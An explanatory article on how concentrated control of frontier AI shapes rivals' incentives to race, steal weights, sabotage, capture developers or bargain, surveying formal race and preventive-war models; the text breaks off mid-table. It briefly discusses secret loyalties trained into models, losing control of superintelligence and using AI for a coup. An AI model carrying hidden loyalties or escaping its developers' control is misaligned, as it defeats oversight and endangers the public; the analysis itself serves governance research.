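# How concentrated control over a powerful AI system or its developer shapes the incentives of rivals

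## What concentrated control over AI means and who the rivals are

Control over artificial intelligence is concentrated when one actor or a small group decides how a highly capable AI system is trained, used and shared. This controller may be a government, a company, a faction inside either, or a single person. A rival is anyone who stands to lose if the controller's advantage grows. Rivals can rush to build their own system, steal or sabotage the controller's system, try to take it over from within, reach an agreement with the controller, or wait. Scholars of international relations, game theorists and AI researchers have asked which of these responses concentration encourages, and when it encourages the dangerous ones.

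The question is practical because so few organisations can train frontier systems, the most capable of their day. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind such systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the best grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, covers the concentration of power in groups with "access to or ownership of" powerful AI. A rival may want only access or only ownership.

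### Control of a system, control of a developer

Control over an AI system has four parts: the weights, the computing power, the training instructions and access. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could carry away on a disk or two. But running the model takes a cluster of expensive chips, so the weights are of little use without computing power. The people who write the training instructions shape what the system does and whose orders it follows. They could, in principle, give it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Whoever administers access decides which outsiders may use the model and for how long. Most customers of frontier AI have only access. Kimi K3 is an exception because it is an open-weight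 model, which means that Moonshot publishes the weights for anyone to run, and it cannot take them back.

A developer is an organisation that trains frontier systems. It can be controlled through ownership, its board, the law and, in extreme cases, coercion by a state. In March 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label is usually applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic sued twice, and a federal judge paused the designation. Such a label doesn't transfer model weights or shares, so any influence it gives the state comes from hurting the firm.

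For eighteen days in June 2026, a US government department held a veto over who could use two of Anthropic's models, although the company still had the models and its owners and board had not changed. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using them inside or outside the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. According to CNA's *US lifts export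 controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again a few days before it lifted the controls on 30 June.

A rival can also gain control of the system without gaining control of its developer. A spy service that copies the weights gets the system, but the developer's owners, board and legal standing stay the same. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no developer can currently prevent a determined state from stealing the weights. They place AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes would get any company to level four. Sacking the chief executive or nationalising the firm would not recover a stolen copy.

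### States, firms and factions

Woodward and Rogoyski divide states into producers (in practice, the United States and China) and dependent states (all others, to varying degrees). The obvious rival is the other producer. But the June order also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, without warning or contractual remedy. An ally in that position also stands to lose from the controller's growing advantage, which makes it a rival in the sense used here, even if it is friendly.

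Rival firms' incentives depend heavily on whether a leader can keep its lead. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the claim, in an internal Google memo leaked in 2023, that AI developers have "no moat", meaning nothing to stop one from overtaking another. If so, every developer has a reason to keep competing. By contrast, an expert comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that incumbents can use bottlenecks in computing power and distribution, exclusive supply deals and defensive lawsuits to hold back newcomers. A firm that expects this also has a reason to hurry, or to look for a protector.

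A faction is a group inside the controlling state or firm, such as some of the executives, part of the board, a ministry or the research staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) described researchers and employees who feared that their executives would put profits before safety, and insiders who wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills's sources are unnamed, so it is hard to judge how many people hold these views. Factions rarely have their own data centres and cannot race in the ordinary sense, but they may have a password, a vote or the authority to sign off on decisions.

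Rivals draw less clear lines between the three. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that reached superhuman play at the board game Go. The analysts consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. A private firm's lead can therefore provoke a foreign government even when the firm's own government has little say over it.

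### What a rival can do

| Response | What the rival does | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Speeds up its own development to get there first | Computing power, talent and a lead small enough to close |
| Copy or steal | Runs published weights, takes secret ones, or trains a model on the leader's outputs (distillation) | A way in, then computing power of its own |
| Sabotage | Damages the leader's data centres, chip supply or training runs, by cyberattack or by force | Reach, and a stomach for retaliation |
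| Capture | Gains control of the existing system or developer by legal, political, financial or covert means | Authority over the developer, money, or people inside it |
| Bargain | Trades its own concessions for limits on the leader or a share of the benefits | Something the leader wants, and some way to check on promises |
| Ally | Joins the leader for access and protection, or pools resources with others left out | Partners with overlapping interests |
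| Wait | Avoids costly moves and watches | Confidence that the lead will not become permanent |

Preventive action means sabotaging or attacking someone now to keep them from becoming stronger later. Some strategists expect states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening preventive action, an arrangement called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

Rivals can combine these responses. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, pool computing capability with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve, which combines bargaining, allying and copying. Not every rival can use every response. A large state could attempt all seven, but a firm that bombed a competitor's data centre would soon be shut down. For a faction, capture is the natural response, since the system it wants already exists and the faction is already inside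 the organisation that controls it.

### The ideas behind the arguments

Much of the debate is about *decisive strategic advantage*, a position in which one actor can secure the outcomes it wants against all others and keep that position. For example, a state might have AI systems that could disable every other country's armed forces before they reacted, and could go on doing so. It is disputed whether AI could provide such an advantage. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear", partly because the would-be hegemon must also bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a narrow lead would be enough. They compare AI progress to a staircase, where an actor on step 30 might dominate one on step 15, but there may be no single step that gives an actor power over whoever is one step below. They add that theft makes a fifteen-step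 gap hard to maintain.

Rivals, however, act on what they believe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Patell and Guest base their paper on perception, since a foreign government that expects an American advantage may take preventive action whether or not the advantage was ever feasible. Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as science fiction, and rivals who don't believe in a threat won't be provoked by it. These arguments rest on theory and on older technologies, and no one has yet observed a state facing an AI lead that it believed was decisive.

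In a *security dilemma*, the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe, and the other side responds in kind. Suppose a state builds an AI system to find security flaws in its own power grid's software. The same system could find flaws in a neighbour's grid, so the neighbour builds one too.

A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. Suppose the leader promises never to use its system against a weaker neighbour. Both know that nothing will make the leader keep the promise once the system is finished, so the neighbour attacks while it can, although both would have preferred the deal. Better information does not solve this problem. Patell and Guest cite work by the political scientist Robert Powell in which a coming shift of power makes bargaining collapse even though each side knows everything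 about the other. A possible remedy is *restraint*, in which the leader demonstrates a commitment not to threaten other states' survival even if AI gives it the ability to do so.

The *prisoner's dilemma* and the *trust dilemma* (or stag hunt) are simple games that differ in one number. The table gives the payoff to one of two identical states.

| This state's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
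| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as its advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, counting the dangers of a race between two | 4 | 1 |
| Race, counting the dangers of winning as well | 2 | 1 |

The first three rows come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use the numbers only to rank outcomes. In the advocates' view, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. A state that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Two shops face the same problem when both cut prices and end up poorer. The third row makes the shared race more dangerous, but racing is still the better choice because 1 is more than 0.

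The fourth row, an illustration, does change it. If winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner is likely to lose control of what it has built, a state does best by doing whatever the other does. Similarly, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but each will settle for a hare if he suspects the other will leave. There are now two stable outcomes, everyone holding back and everyone racing, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds conditions under which a moratorium serves a state's own interest, though it concedes that the room for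 one currently looks limited. The main disagreement between these papers and advocates of racing is over what winning alone would be worth.

### Fewer racers, more to lose

Concentration reduces the number of racers but gives those left outside more to lose. If five leading developers merged into one, they would stop racing each other, and two governments can agree on a limit more easily than twenty. While several developers are roughly level, a customer or country excluded by one can go to another, but a single controller would leave it with no other supplier. In June, Anthropic argued that the ability that had alarmed the government was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, which left fewer substitutes among the top models (O'Brien,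 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By July, the White House was deciding who received the latest models, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it gives approvals.

The strength of this incentive depends on the stakes, which race models describe with a few quantities. The *lead* is how far the controller's AI is ahead of the next rival's, in capability or in time. The *winner's advantage* is how much more the first to succeed gains than the others, ranging from nothing to everything. *Enmity* is how much worse off an actor is if a rival succeeds than if the actor itself succeeds. If the actors are friendly and the technology is only moderately useful, a monopoly might provoke little more than complaints about the price. If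 they are enemies and the winner takes everything, the loser has a reason to try almost anything on the list. Spreading the technology widely is not a sure solution, because someone then has to monitor and govern powerful capabilities held by many actors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor wide distribution is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration should explain why the available means of correction would fail.

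### Capability and access at the end of 2026

Three American firms, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, make the most capable publicly available AI models. Each released new flagship models with closed weights within a ten-day period in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The best Chinese model is up to nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The American firms also restrict access to some models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, its top model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified, and Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased systems that only they can use, which Mills's more than two dozen sources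 describe as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources also report a debate over whether to keep future frontier models permanently internal. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Outside checks on the developers are only beginning. On 3 December, six companies that had signed the Trump administration's AI accord, including these three, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

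## What formal models of AI races show

Concentration leaves fewer racers, but each may lose more by coming second. A formal model can show which effect is larger under explicit assumptions. The models treat the racers as players in a game and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing its own choice alone. They show how firms or states would behave given certain aims and beliefs, and which of those would have to change before the behaviour did. None of them estimates how likely a disaster is in the real world.

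### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later ones refer to. In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

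A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves aside teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The number μ measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That extra point seldom makes up for a difference in capability when μ is 10, but when μ is 0.1, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

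Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation, since developers knew what money and skills they had but not how hard the problem was. Every team then chooses the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ.
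- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Every team has a reason to cut precautions a little more as long as the gain from doing so exceeds the loss. The cutting stops when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en) and a probability of disaster of 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, all teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

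If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take the most risk. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the best team is weak. For μ below en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's margin over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it, so the leader chooses Δ/e. With e = 0.5, a leader whose margin is 0.2 accepts a 60% risk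 of disaster, while one whose margin is 0.5 can choose full safety.

This is the closest the model comes to concentrated control, and it offers an argument for such control, because a controller that is far enough ahead has no need to be reckless. But the lead it needs grows in proportion to the enmity between rivals.

### Halving the number of racers

Without information, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product, en. Four teams are therefore exactly as dangerous as two teams with twice the enmity. The table sets μ = 1 and compares four teams with two. The percentages follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

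| Racers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The last column uses the paper's formula for public information when μ is at least e, which is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). For four teams at e = 0.5 this is 1 − 0.4 + 0.0125, or 61.25%. For two teams at e = 1 it is 1 − 1/3 + 0, or 66.7%.

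If four teams merge into two and their enmity (how much a team loses when a rival wins) stays the same, the risk falls whether each team knows nobody's capability, only its own, or everyone's. If their enmity doubles, the risk stays the same when teams know nobody's capability, falls by about one percentage point when each knows only its own, and rises when each knows everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers in most situations, based on a model that assumes enmity stays constant when the number of teams changes. In practice, enmity may well rise if each merger leaves excluded customers and states with fewer alternative suppliers.

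Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness, because a weak and therefore reckless team becomes less likely to win. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

All these results assume that skimping on safety is the only way to compete. In the models, no team can steal the leader's weights, damage its data centres, take over its board or make an agreement with it. The teams also start as equals, and chance decides who leads.

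### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

States, unlike Armstrong's teams, can agree to hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when such an agreement would be stable. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, the expected loss from a shared catastrophe.

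Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first. A country at the baseline pace has a smaller chance, x, against an accelerating rival, so a country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. The higher chance is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating reduces the country's payoff by c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, the game is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

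For instance, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. Each country can expect 6 if both keep to the baseline, and 7.6 − c if it accelerates alone. If c = 1, accelerating alone yields 6.6, so each country is tempted to do it, but if c = 2 it yields only 5.6, and an agreement would hold.

But c affects a country's choice only while its rival is holding back. Once the rival accelerates, both countries bear c either way, so accelerating is always the better choice. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates the whole danger. If two reckless projects were sufficiently more dangerous than one, a country might do better to stay slow even if its rival raced.

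The countries also agree on the size of the prize and the danger. A controller could easily know more than its rivals about what its own system might do. Suppose the controller puts c at 2 and its rival puts c at 1. The rival then accelerates regardless of what the controller does, and a controller that foresees this accelerates too, although it believes both would be better off if neither did.

In a second version of the game, the countries choose repeatedly and earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is a distant prospect. In the example with c = 1, accelerating alone brings a net 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds if it earns each country about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be 0.6. That is a demanding condition, because a country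 that pulled ahead alone would normally expect to earn more from its better products. The threat of permanent acceleration in reply makes restraint easier, provided that each side can detect a breach. Even so, an agreement is hardest to sustain when the leading country seems about to reach AGI.

Abraham and colleagues leave the value of c open. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it must be large if the case for racing is right. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. But if a system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it. Adversaries who foresaw the system's power would have a reason to attack before it was finished, a danger studied in models of preventive war. The few people who controlled the system would also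 hold the same advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup more likely to succeed. A state would have to get past all three dangers to benefit from winning the race.

The paper illustrates this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. The threshold was 50% in the earlier illustration, where mutual restraint was worth only 3. A state needs less trust in its rival when it has more to lose from a race, and the paper concludes that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

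Another example in the same paper shows how much the decision to build depends on beliefs about the rival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally fatal, it will build. If it were nearly certain that China would hold back, the 10% risk would be reason enough to stop. RAND's formula and *The Manhattan Trap* therefore describe compatible games, but the size of c can't be derived from the mathematics.

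### If winning is not decisive

All these games have a finish line and a winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is pointless if winning confers no decisive advantage. They note that a race needs a definite end, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. If the first state to build AGI cannot dominate the others, the losers remain independent, at least jointly, and may catch up. In the RAND model, this would bring B closer to A. If B were 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and a much smaller danger would make restraint stable.

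Besides theft, they point to diminishing returns from computing power and data, which make it more expensive to advance the frontier than to catch up to it. A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs. Even if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the speed would make humans more likely to lose control of it, in which case no group would hold the advantage. They concede that better algorithms might avoid the diminishing returns and produce a large lead.

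To represent this, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Their numbers support this conclusion only weakly. A state gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. For that state to hold back, racing alone would have to be worth less than mutual restraint, as it is in *The Manhattan Trap*.

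Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, by showing that it wants the advantage and that restraint won't last. Their table does not capture this effect. In July 2025 they did not think an AGI race was under way, so on their view a government that treats a race as inevitable may start one. Their evidence was that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries.

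Despite the two critiques, racing would still make sense if the prize were large but not decisive, so that rivals would not go to war over it, and the risk of losing control were small. The reasons to race would then be ordinary ones of profit and influence. The critiques are strongest against those who claim that the winner takes everything, because a race for such a prize would also be the most dangerous.

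### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

In the RAND model both countries start level, which a controller and its rivals do not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, models a leader and a laggard who each choose to race or to pause. A winner that has raced brings about a catastrophe with probability 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A winner that has paused causes none. Four quantities shape the choice:

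- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W.
- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the laggard wins in spite of the gap.

Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states race or both pause, and let s = 0.85 be the safety of a state that races. A state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if C is at least (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1. It will pause even against a rival that races if C is at least (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × q − 1. Both thresholds rise with q, which is higher for the laggard because its rival is stronger, so it takes a worse catastrophe to make the laggard pause than to make the leader pause.

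The combinations produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, in Preemption both race, and Trust is the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The following table applies the paper's formulas to illustrative cases that are not taken from the paper. It assumes a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), so a gap of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both states pause or both race.

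| Cost of lost control | Two equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C = 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| C = 2 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | The leader pauses, the laggard races (Subversion) |
| C = 5 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
| C = 10 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

A lead can either destroy a pause or secure it. At C = 2, two equal states could keep an agreement, but once one pulls ahead, the other races whatever the leader does. The leader still prefers to pause, even though its chance of winning drops from 88% to 62%. At C = 5, the leader is willing to pause whatever the laggard does, so the laggard no longer fears a reckless opponent and pauses too. In this model, then, whether concentration provokes a race depends on how bad the laggard believes a catastrophe would be.

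A smaller prize helps in either case. For two equal states, lowering the prize W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which a mutual pause can hold from about 1.6 to 0.8. More uncertainty also helps, because a racing state can be less sure that recklessness will win the race.

These results depend on how a pause is defined in the model. After both states pause, one of them still wins, but does so safely. The leader keeps its 88% chance of winning, so it gives up little by pausing, while the laggard finds a pause unattractive. A moratorium that froze everyone's capability for decades, or divided the gains in advance, would change both states' reasons for signing.

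The model also includes no penalty for racing in vain, so a laggard with no hope of winning will race if C is low enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, treats laggards differently. In its game, two states gain knowledge over time. Each can wait until it understands a technology better, or deploy it now in either a safer or a more powerful version. A laggard that is far behind holds off because it has little to gain from cutting corners, but a capable laggard that greatly fears its opponent's victory will gamble. If the capable laggard catches up, the risk of a shared disaster falls because it no longer needs to gamble. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

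On this account, a controller has most to fear from a bitter rival close behind. Neither model can be used to determine whether a gap of up to nine months, like the one between the best American and Chinese systems, counts as close. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the total risk. If a dangerous technology becomes somewhat safer, states may deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

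### When fear of catastrophe does not slow the race

In the two-state models above, a large enough catastrophe gives the states a reason to hold back. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether competitors hold back. Tan starts from the economics of irreversible investments, where uncertainty usually makes it worthwhile to wait. A firm that waits can learn from a competitor's mistake without suffering the damage. In the AI race, waiting would not protect the firm, because a catastrophe would hit everybody.

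The argument compares the payoffs from deploying first and from following. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that the system is safe, D the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, I the cost of deployment and S the follower's share of the value. The state that deploys first can expect (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower can expect SπV − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so the size of D does not affect which payoff is larger. Leading is better than following when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

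Suppose I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20 and the follower gets no benefit. A state would rather lead than follow once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". At V = 3, leading yields −2.6 and following yields −4. If D doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −6.6 and −8, and leading is still better by 1.4.

The result depends on Tan comparing only leading and following, and leaving out what a state would get if both waited. If waiting together is worth 0, it beats −2.6, and the two states are in a trust dilemma. Tan's cancellation is the same effect as in the RAND model, where c drops out once the rival has decided to accelerate. It explains why a state that is sure its rival will deploy isn't reassured by being careful. But it doesn't show that the rival must deploy, so it gives less reason to dismiss voluntary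 agreements than Tan believes.

Tan's extension to unequal safety is more troubling, because it applies to well-meaning developers. If a developer believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%, letting the rival go first adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. With D = 20, avoiding that is worth 4 to the developer, on top of the ordinary gain from leading. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more eager it is to deploy first. Two developers can each believe that the other's system is less safe. Tan finds such reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

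Sharing the prize weakens the pressure to lead. If the follower is guaranteed a quarter of the value, the threshold for V above which leading is better than following doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. If the follower is guaranteed half, no prize is large enough to make leading better. Tan therefore favours arrangements that share the winner's gains or make the winner itself pay for the damage it causes. These arrangements would have to remain enforceable after one side had won, which is difficult if the winner has a decisive advantage.

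*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, begins with a game played once between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most growth, but both states choose sabotage. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition less stable. By contrast, repeated play encourages restraint in Abraham and colleagues' game, so its effect depends largely on what the players can do to each other between rounds. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

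These models all treat each state as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that a government guides its developers' choices and can always move resources from safety to speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists struggles inside each country, including the American election cycle, among its model's omissions. This simplification matters a great deal when control is concentrated. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the domestic power of a few controllers as a danger to the state, but the controllers might see that power as part of what they gain by winning. They could then prefer to race even if the country as a whole would do better to stop. A faction might also try to seize the developer, and analyzing that contest requires a different kind of model.

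### What rivals know about each other

In every row of the table comparing four teams with two, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally, and call it an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. Teams that know they are closely matched have a strong reason to undercut each other on safety. Without that knowledge, a team must allow that it may already be well ahead, in which case taking more risk would only endanger its own success.

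Partial knowledge has mixed effects. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) at μ = 2 run no risk without information, a 33% risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42% risk if each knows both. Public knowledge is worse here because even strong teams can be reckless if their capabilities happen to be close, whereas private knowledge makes a winner reckless only if every team is weak. When enmity is low and recklessness matters a lot, the order reverses, as in the table's first two rows.

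This seems to favor secrecy about progress, but the paper adds that secrecy can hinder trust. Tan argues for monitoring because a leader that can confirm that its rival is far from finishing can wait until its own system is safe. Near the end of the race, however, the same monitoring shows the laggard that it is about to lose, and it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan makes this argument only in words; the equations include no uncertainty about the rival's progress.

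The two papers assume different kinds of uncertainty. In Armstrong's model, teams share the same prior estimate of everyone's chances, and none has special reason to panic. In Tan's, states fear that their rival is closer than it looks. Openness will calm rivals if they usually overestimate a controller's lead, but may alarm them if they underestimate it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* conjectures that uncertainty about relative capability would leave more room for a moratorium, but does not derive this.

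An agreement also requires each side to know whether the other is keeping to it. In all the RAND games, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate, so evidence of compliance supports restraint. But an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn how capable the other side is. *The Manhattan Trap* takes this trade-off from research on arms control by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who find that states often reject monitoring because it would expose too much. The paper suggests that the trade-off may be less severe for superintelligence, because the enormous data centres it would require are visible from outside, and watching them reveals little that an adversary doesn't already know. It concedes that agreements would be harder to police if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or to do it with much less computing power.

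## Why a rival might act before the leader's advantage is complete

In most race models, a rival that falls behind can only take more risks or give up. A real rival could also attack while it still has a chance of stopping the leader, and the theory of preventive war describes when it would do so.

### A promise the leader cannot make

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some division of the disputed stake that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states don't always find it. One of his answers is the commitment problem: a rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. The declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued more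 generally that bargaining fails when power is about to shift so far and so fast that nothing the rising state can hand over today makes up for what the other side will lose.

Suppose a leader and a rival dispute something worth 1 per period to whoever holds it, such as influence over a region. Both value a gain next period at 0.9 times the same gain now, so holding the stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A war permanently settles who holds it, and the rival loses a one-off amount, c, by fighting. If the odds today are even, fighting today is worth 5 − c to the rival.

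The leader can offer the rival at most all of today's stake, worth 1, to keep the peace today. From the next period on, the leader would win a war with probability p, and it has no reason to offer the rival more than the rival could get by fighting then. That amount is 10(1 − p) − c, or zero if c is larger than 10(1 − p). The best peace available to the rival is therefore worth 1 plus 0.9 times that amount.

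- If the leader's odds will rise to 0.55, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − c), or 5.05 − 0.9c. This is more than 5 − c, so a bargain holds even if war costs nothing. (If c is above 4.5, peace is worth 1 and war less than 0.5.)
- If the leader's odds will rise to 0.95, the rival's later share is worth at most 0.5, and nothing once c reaches 0.5. With c = 2, war is worth 3 and peace is worth 1. The rival prefers war whenever c is below 4, which is four periods' worth of the stake.

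The figure of 4 depends on the leader, once it is strong, offering the rival only the least it would accept to avoid a war. At the other extreme, the leader might let the rival have everything the two sides save by not fighting. The table compares the two cases, assuming in the last column that war costs both sides the same.

| Leader's odds next period | Rival prefers war if the leader will bargain hard | Rival prefers war if the leader will give up all the savings |
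| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | Never | Never |
| 0.60 | Cost below 4 | Cost below 0.2 |
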